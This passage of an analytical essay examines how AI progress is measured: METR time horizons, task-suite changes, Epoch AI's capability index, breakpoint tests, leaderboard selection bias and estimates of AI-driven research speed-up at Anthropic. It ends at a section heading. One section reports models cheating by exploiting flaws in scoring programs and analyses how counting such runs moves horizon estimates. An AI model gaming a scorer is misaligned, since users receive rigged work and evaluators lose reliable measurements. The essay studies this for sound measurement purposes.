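Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the flat stretch may have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. In the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose about 11-fold, from 5 minutes to 57, and most of that rise was in the flat stretch. In the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, it rose less than sixfold. These three estimates are too noisy to establish a slowdown, but the first increase probably deserves less weight than its size suggests.

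The human times may also be wrong. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the tasks than people who do similar work in their regular jobs. But leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimates, since people who fail would often have needed more time than those who succeed.

Such errors affect the estimated horizons much more than the rate at which they grow. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the trend line moves up by one doubling without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with published code, found this pattern in METR's data. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling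 time always changed by less than 10%.

METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, an error that would affect the measured rate of progress and that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for. If a task that would take the same person ten times as long as another appeared to take only eight times as long, progress would look about 10% slower than it was.

### New tasks and a corrected fit

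When METR moved to its current suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Re-testing models on the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A doubling time about 20% shorter means a rate of progress about 26% higher, although METR describes progress as 20% more rapid.

The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between these two models, which are an extreme pair, grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

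METR also switched testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, this change alone lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new suite, it made very little difference for the three models METR compared.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is a noticeable change in level, but only about a third of a doubling. If the cut had grown steadily from zero to 20% over a two-year series, it would have lengthened a doubling time of 89 days to about 92.

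### Runs in which the model cheats

Sometimes a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones.

In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Even if time horizons doubled every 89 days, they would take more than a year to grow that much.

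Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has problems. Counting them as failures makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out makes the horizon too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because those runs would otherwise have been failures. Counting them as successes changes what the horizon measures to whether the model can get past the scorer by any means.

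Counting cheating as failure seems the best default for estimating useful work, since a user who gets a rigged result doesn't have a working program. But if newer models cheat more often, this rule can make progress look too slow, while counting cheating as success can make it look too fast. METR published all the figures, which lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the rule, but it didn't consider any of them robust. The two higher figures are also far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so they come from extending the fitted curve to lengths where METR has no data.

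### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

METR can't put an upper limit on a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of them. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the technology site The Decoder, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model reliably solved three of those five and failed the other two, a 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from 23% to 88%. METR couldn't tell from this whether the model's 50% horizon was above or below 16 hours.

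Because the curve slopes gently, a small error in the measured success rate produces a large error in the estimated horizon. With β at 0.6, if a model's measured success rate is 60% at a task length where its true rate is 50%, its estimated horizon will be about 1.6 times too long.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours is apparently the estimate from before the March correction, since Lee gives 12.) METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the next model in its series.

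More long tasks would make the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee calculates that having a programmer attempt a 160-hour task once would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find one willing to spend a month on it.

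A wide interval for the newest model's horizon doesn't make the long-run trend equally uncertain. Suppose 11 record-setting models come out evenly spaced over two years, and their horizons double every 89 days. The table shows how the fitted doubling time changes if the newest model's horizon is half or twice as long as measured, both for this series and for one with only four models over six months.

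| Series | Newest horizon halved | As measured | Newest horizon doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models over two years | 94 days | 89 days | 84 days |
| 4 models over six months | 159 days | 89 days | 62 days |

In the longer series, the horizon has doubled about eight times, so an error of one doubling in one model has little effect on the slope. Even if the newest model's horizon were as uncertain as that of Opus 4.6, which is estimated at 12 hours but could be anywhere from 5 to 66, the fitted doubling time would stay between 78 and 96 days. In the shorter series, the horizon has had time to double only twice, so the same error changes the conclusion.

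This calculation changes one model at a time. All the recent models attempt the same few long tasks, so a fault in those tasks can move several horizons together and affect the trend more than a change to one model would.

A newer estimate comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a different task suite to measure what the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. It puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra was close to saturating this suite too. The same researchers had earlier predicted only that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The result isn't comparable with METR's series because the tasks and elicitation differ, and adding it there would make capability appear to collapse.

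### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Lee points out that real work often depends on other tasks and other people, and that its goals can change. METR says much the same about its suite. It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the agents' work as a whole.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, addresses part of this problem. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one task, METR's staff considered none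 of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", so models can improve rapidly and still do poorly on these tasks.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, based on data from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that this gap is growing, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the gap exists.

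Naam's factor of 33 compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours. That horizon is extrapolated from the ECI using the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The highest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, even though the model is older.

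The two scales also use different kinds of human time. METR's tasks are meant to reflect what a new hire or freelancer could do, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are based on its own researchers, this difference alone could account for much of the gap, and messier tasks could explain the rest.

But whatever the cause, a manager would be badly wrong to read METR's chart as showing the length of research task that can safely be left to an AI agent. Naam is right about this, and METR itself warns against that reading.

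OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeeded at research tasks that OpenAI staff delegated to them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

To turn these figures into rough horizons, one can place each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through each month's two points.

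| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On OpenAI's real tasks, the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time has a doubling time between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 (about 4.3 months) and since 2019 (about 6.5 months). The length at which they succeed 80% of the time has grown very little, because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

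This may be why Naam, who uses 80% success and looks at June to October, finds that real work is falling further behind the forecasts. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The 80% figures in the table are much less reliable than the 50% ones, because all four success rates are below 50% and the curve has to extend well beyond them to reach 80%. Naam had data on more task lengths. His figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI agrees with the table, but only after he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

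The 80% horizon is the better guide for a user who needs an agent to work with little supervision, and slow progress on it would matter to that user. Someone who can easily check the results and discard failures may benefit just as much from a longer 50% horizon. Neither measure supports a claim that progress on real work has stopped.

OpenAI's tasks are also not a fixed test, because its staff choose which ones to delegate. The company warns that those choices may have changed as the agents improved, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit the agents.

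A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies so much between kinds of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. Suppose staff delegated only these two kinds of task. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, overall success would rise from about 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

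The success rates may also be too generous. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Like any constant error, this would affect the level but not necessarily the trend.

Anchor items would help OpenAI distinguish improvements in its agents from changes in what people delegate to them. The company could give each new generation of agents the same sample of tasks from March, but it would have to recreate the code and tools as they were then. Researchers could also estimate how long each task would take a human before seeing whether the agent succeeded, so that success wouldn't make the task seem shorter in hindsight.

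## Detecting a change in the rate of progress

To measure acceleration, a researcher fits one line to the results before some date and another to the results after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the rate has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. The ratio depends on the scale of the measurements, and things other than faster progress can change it.

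### Choosing a scale

Whether progress appears to speed up can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the task length that models can manage doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Measured in hours, the first increase is 1 and the last is 8, so progress has become eight times as fast. Measured in doublings, every increase is 1, so the rate is constant. The same results form an exponential curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

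METR and Epoch AI fit their trends to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an acceleration on their charts means that the doubling time has shortened. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behaves like this logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability on their version of the index. If C rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold every year. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line when plotted on the index and as an exponential curve when plotted in hours.

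The right scale depends on the purpose. Hours may be better for estimating how much work an AI agent can take over. But any exponential trend always accelerates on that scale, so an acceleration in hours can't show that something about AI development has changed. Showing that requires a scale on which the old trend was a straight line.

### Jumps and release schedules

A one-off jump can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If an index normally rises 8 points a year and a new technique adds 6 points at once, the index gains 14 points in the year that includes the jump. The following year, it gains 8 again. Distinguishing the jump from a steeper trend requires results from well after the jump.

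The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows signs of both a faster rate of progress and a one-time jump. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to record-setting models of the older kind. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6 (the ratio of the unrounded slopes is about 2.2). When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is almost nine months of progress at the old rate.

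By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above the older line extended to that date. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the steeper slope for the other 13.5. So if the older line is right, a jump alone can't explain the ECI's rise.

A faster release schedule can also look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves by a steady 10 points a year, and the companies switch from releasing a model once a year to releasing one every two months. The best public model goes from being six months out of date on average to one month. The yearly average of the best public score then rises by 14.2 points in the year of the change and by 10 points in all other years. Drawing straight lines between the scores of successive releases, instead of holding the best score flat until the next release, removes this effect.

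### The best of many noisy scores

A frontier series shows the highest score so far at each date, so it favours lucky results. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score among two equally good models will be 0.56 standard errors too high on average, and the top score among ten will be 1.54 standard errors too high.

This bias affects the slope if the number of contenders changes. The 90% intervals on the ECI records set in 2026 suggest a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the number of nearly equal contenders grew from two to ten within a year, the bias would grow from 1.0 to 2.8 points. That would add about a month and a half of progress to the measured gain.

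Luck at the start of a series can matter more. GPT-4 set the first record on Epoch AI's older line in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The table shows how the slope ratio changes if GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that interval, or if the fit leaves GPT-4 out.

| Treatment of GPT-4 | Older models, points a year | Reasoning models, points a year | Slope ratio |
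|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Bottom of its 90% interval | 8.8 | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| Left out | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

GPT-4 led for most of a year, so leaving it out may hide a real period of slow progress. But a single uncertain score shouldn't be the difference between finding that progress sped up by a third and finding that its speed more than doubled. The last row also suggests that the older kind of model was already improving quickly in 2024.

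### Undisclosed selection among variants

Developers can add to this bias by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes are turned into a score for each model. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

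Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately and choose which one to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, without telling the site, to test the effect of selection alone. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

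If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect but report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The bias is certainly upward, but these simulations don't establish its size.

Some of the gain from selection can be real. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and part of that gap may reflect a real difference between them. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the winner's lead is luck. New votes collected after the winner is chosen would show how much of the lead remains.

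Selection distorts a trend only if the amount of selection changes. A developer who goes from 3 private variants to 27 would gain about 12 points from luck alone. Outsiders can't subtract this gain without knowing how many variants there were, so Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result and limit private tests. Chatbot Arena isn't in Ho and colleagues' index, but the same bias can arise on any benchmark that allows private attempts.

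### Fitting a breakpoint

Ho and colleagues look for an acceleration with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. One way to write such a trend is

capability = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the release date and t₀ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. The fitting procedure tests different breakpoints and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 2.

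The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which they had set the rate of progress themselves. In a typical set-up, capability rises by 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. The simulation gives each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards those too close to 0% or 100%. The researchers then estimate capabilities from the remaining scores and look for a break in the trend among the frontier models.

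With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold increase only slightly sooner than a doubling.

The method also detected accelerations in data with a constant rate of progress. The false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

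Trying to detect a change early raises the risk of a false alarm, because a few months of data give a very imprecise slope. Suppose a new frontier model comes out every month and each capability value has a standard error of 0.05 units, which is about a month of progress. After three months, the standard error of the new slope is 0.27 units a year, about half of the old rate. After a year, it is 0.04.

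If the researcher knew the old rate and fixed the date of the break in advance, a steady trend would appear to have doubled in speed only about 2% of the time, even with just three months of data. But the method searches for the best-fitting date and estimates both slopes, so noise has many more chances to produce a steep final segment. This probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 38%.

On real data from 2023 onwards, the method put the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just short of the threshold. With the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024.

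Whether or not progress had accelerated, a result of 2.05 would have been almost as probable as 1.95, but it would have counted as a detection. The result of 1.95 is therefore not evidence against an acceleration. A threshold is useful for deciding when to investigate, but the estimated ratio and its uncertainty are more informative about how fast progress has become.

### What an alarm is worth

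Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. The 90% is an assumption, since Ho and colleagues report how long detection takes rather than a single detection rate. In 1,000 such situations, progress has accelerated in 200, and the method detects 180 of them. In the other 800, a false-positive rate of 38% produces 304 false alarms. About 37% of the alarms (180 of 484) are therefore real.

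| False-positive rate | Chance of real acceleration after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 2.8% |
| 38% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 54% | 29% | 5.2% |

An alarm at the average false-positive rate is 2.4 times as probable if progress has accelerated as if it has not. That justifies a closer look, but not a claim that progress has accelerated. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence in the other direction, because it is about six times as probable without an acceleration as with one. But that ratio depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the method found only 60% of real accelerations, the chance of an acceleration after no alarm would be about 14%.

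An analyst can combine alarms from different measures, but only if their errors are independent. Two independent alarms would raise the 20% to about 58%. If both measures include the same benchmarks or respond to the same lucky record, the second alarm adds much less.

### The evidence for a speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI fitted a trend with a breakpoint to ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 set a new record. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with the ECI rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The second slope was 1.85 times the first, which Epoch AI's summary rounds up to a 90% acceleration.

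A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which measure how closely a line fits and penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in about 90% of the resamples on AIC and 80% on BIC.

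The Bayes factor alone would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 59%. The Bayes factor may be somewhat too high, because the penalty treats the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter even though the computer tried 5,000 possible dates. Successive records in a running maximum also aren't independent observations.

Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals are more informative than the single ratio. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data support some acceleration, but it could be anything from a modest increase to a tripling. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

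That interval ends shortly before the first reasoning models came out, but they could still have caused the acceleration. A continuous fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a jump in scores. If there was one, the second line must start rising earlier to reach the higher scores. Extended backwards, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models crosses the line for older models in early February 2024, about seven months before the jump. A jump in September could therefore make a continuous fit put the break in spring. Faster improvement in the older kind of model could also have contributed, so the date alone isn't enough to determine the cause.

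The same method estimates that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. This supports the claim that progress sped up during 2024, but not that its rate doubled.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) asks a harder question than whether a bent line fits better than a straight one. The study, from April 2026, compares how well eight kinds of curve predict results that came after the data used to fit them. It uses four measures:

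- the ECI, with one older model added so that the data begin in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from results on individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML, the test of machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways to check whether the result depends on the choice of data points. The first version includes only models that set a record, and the second includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third uses the best score available on each day. The fourth uses straight lines between records, which removes the effect of more frequent releases. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held in all four.

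The eight curves differ in what they imply about the amount gained each year:

| Curve | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Grows, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Grows by the same amount each year |
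| Power law | Grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | Grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Grows without limit as a finite date approaches |

These gains are measured on each measure's own scale. METR's horizons are on a log scale, so a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially.

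Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted everything that came later. It then repeated this, adding one observation each time. The main score was the average error on results up to six months ahead, a period Epoch AI chose beforehand. This is a better test than how closely a curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit closely by following the noise and will then usually predict badly.

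Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best overall predictions for the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML.

The three positive results are not fully independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index share several benchmarks, including FrontierMath. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that developers have trained models specifically for these fields, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

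The WeirdML result could mean that the acceleration was limited in this way. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the data cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, which makes the old slope imprecise. A real change could easily have gone unnoticed, so the result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

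Epoch AI also gave reasoning models their own line in the winning curve knowing that they had become important, which a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known. The validation shows that the distinction is useful for organising past results, but not that someone could have predicted the acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the "reasoning model" label covers several changes that happened within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

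### Curves that agree about the past and not the future

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. It judged which curves were close to the best by leaving out single observations or short blocks of data and checking whether the best curve changed. It describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

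An example shows why the curves are so hard to tell apart. Suppose an index starts at 0 and rises by 8 points a year for two years, then by 15 points a year for the next two, reaching 46. The table compares this bent line with the closest straight line and the closest quadratic curve over the four years.

| Curve | Largest gap from the bent line in the four years | Six months later | One year later | Two years later |
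|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.5 points | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| Bent line | – | 54 | 61 | 76 |
| Quadratic | 1.3 points | 56 | 67 | 90 |

The bent line and the quadratic never differ by more than 1.3 points over the period with data, which is less than the standard error of a typical ECI record from 2026. Six months after the data ends, they are still less than 3 points apart. After two years, the gap is almost 14 points, or nearly a year of progress at the faster rate. The gap grows because the bent line's rate stays constant after a single change, while the quadratic's rate keeps rising.

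A forecaster who accepts that progress accelerated in 2024 still has to decide whether the acceleration is over. A good fit to past results is little help with this, but knowing what caused the acceleration may help more. If it came from adopting a new training method, it may end when developers have exhausted that method. If it came from AI systems helping to develop their successors, it might continue.

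Even the choice between two straight lines affects long forecasts. Ho and colleagues' single trend since 2023 rises by 0.55 units a year, while the part after their breakpoint rises by 0.689. Over three years the difference adds up to 0.42 units, which, on their conversion to time horizons, makes the faster trend's horizon 4.7 times as long.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown fits METR's data as well as continued exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the time horizon grows by less each month, is at 6 June 2025.

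Their curve fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They minimized errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. On METR's logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same at any horizon length. In minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, but one on a 5-minute horizon adds only 0.25, so the newest models almost entirely determine the S-shaped curve.

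Later results have contradicted this first curve. An S-shaped curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's horizons for the best models were around 100 minutes in mid-2025, so an inflection point at that time implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. In early 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more complex explanation, in which a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and the benefit it gets from reasoning, and each factor follows its own S-shaped curve. They show mathematically that multiplying staggered curves of this kind can produce continued rapid growth, because a new technology grows quickly as the previous one levels off. The growth ends if no further breakthrough arrives.

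Their fit puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's existing tasks can't test this forecast well, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is also plausible, and that they mainly want to show how fragile the forecasts are. The failure of their simpler curve doesn't refute that point, because it is another example of a curve that fitted past data closely and soon predicted badly.

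### Checking at every release

Researchers who monitor AI progress usually update their charts whenever an important model comes out, and each update is another chance for a false alarm. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for the next ECI record, assuming the trend since September 2024 continues. For a record set on 8 October 2026, the interval is 163.2 to 172.4. If the trend hasn't changed, a record should have only a 5% chance of landing above its interval, but the chance that at least one of ten independent records does so is about 40%.

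Ho and colleagues call their detection method fairly ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing methods could improve it. Sequential tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit even when researchers check the data repeatedly.

In one such test, the researcher chooses two hypotheses in advance, for example that the rate is still 14 points a year and that it has doubled to 28. After each release, they calculate how much more probable the new result is under the second hypothesis than under the first, and multiply this likelihood ratio by the ratios from earlier releases. If the rate hasn't changed, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many times they check.

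Suppose one new record arrives each quarter, so the expected gain is 3.5 points at the old rate and 7 at the new one. If the gains are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the rate has doubled, a typical result multiplies the product by 4.6. Two such results bring it to 21, which is enough to trigger an alarm after six months. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a typical result multiplies it by only about 2, and the alarm takes five quarters.

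This is slower than the two to three months in Ho and colleagues' simulations, partly because the test requires stronger evidence and this example has fewer releases. The guarantee covers only chance variation under the stated assumptions. If developers start testing more private variants, or an evaluator changes the harness partway through the series, the product can pass 20 even though the models are improving no faster than before.

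## Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with access to the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

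The argument that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic has five steps:

1. The AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, tracks the capability of its models.
2. Since October 2025, the AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.
3. The choice of models doesn't explain the change.
4. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it either.
5. The use of AI in Anthropic's research therefore explains much of it.

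The evidence that the index has risen faster is much stronger than the evidence about why.

### Why a factor of 2 matters

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. One such risk is that AI could speed up AI research so much that extreme capabilities appear suddenly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

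In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That estimate compares the current speed of research with what it would be now if nobody used AI. A slope ratio on the AECI compares the present with the past, so it can give a different answer.

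Suppose an index used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, but would now rise by 20 without AI because the company has hired more researchers. The slope ratio is 2, but AI multiplies the rate by only 1.4. Or suppose new ideas have become harder to find, so the index would now rise by only 10 points a year without AI and rises by 20 with it. AI doubles the rate of progress, but the slope ratio is only about 1.4. A company could therefore cross a threshold for the slope ratio without crossing one for AI's effect on the rate, or the reverse.

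### The estimates side by side

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August risk report with a private version that METR was able to read. The public version describes the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

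| Date (2026) | Who and where | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Below 2 | Research with and without AI |
| August | Anthropic, private version | Just under 2, possibly above | Research with and without AI |
| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up |
| By November | Anthropic, Haiku system card | About 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
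| 5 November | METR | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI since October 2025 and before, with unreleased models |
| 5 November | METR | 1.4 | The same comparison with all developers' models |
| 5 November | METR, overall judgement | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 | Progress on well-specified tasks |

The figures from the two system cards come from thezvi. The increase from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that progress sped up further during the autumn. The first figure is a minimum, and the third differs from the second because METR included more models.

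The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a ratio of 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the faster rise. Whether the ratio has reached 2 is still uncertain. If the error in the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normal, and all ratios were about equally plausible beforehand, the true ratio has about a 40% chance of being above 2.

Bot Mutiny reports that different choices of analysis produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest ratio is barely an acceleration and lies well below the statistical interval, which covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement rather than a confidence interval. It reflects evidence beyond the index, and METR's staff did not all agree on it.

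### Whether the AECI tracks capability

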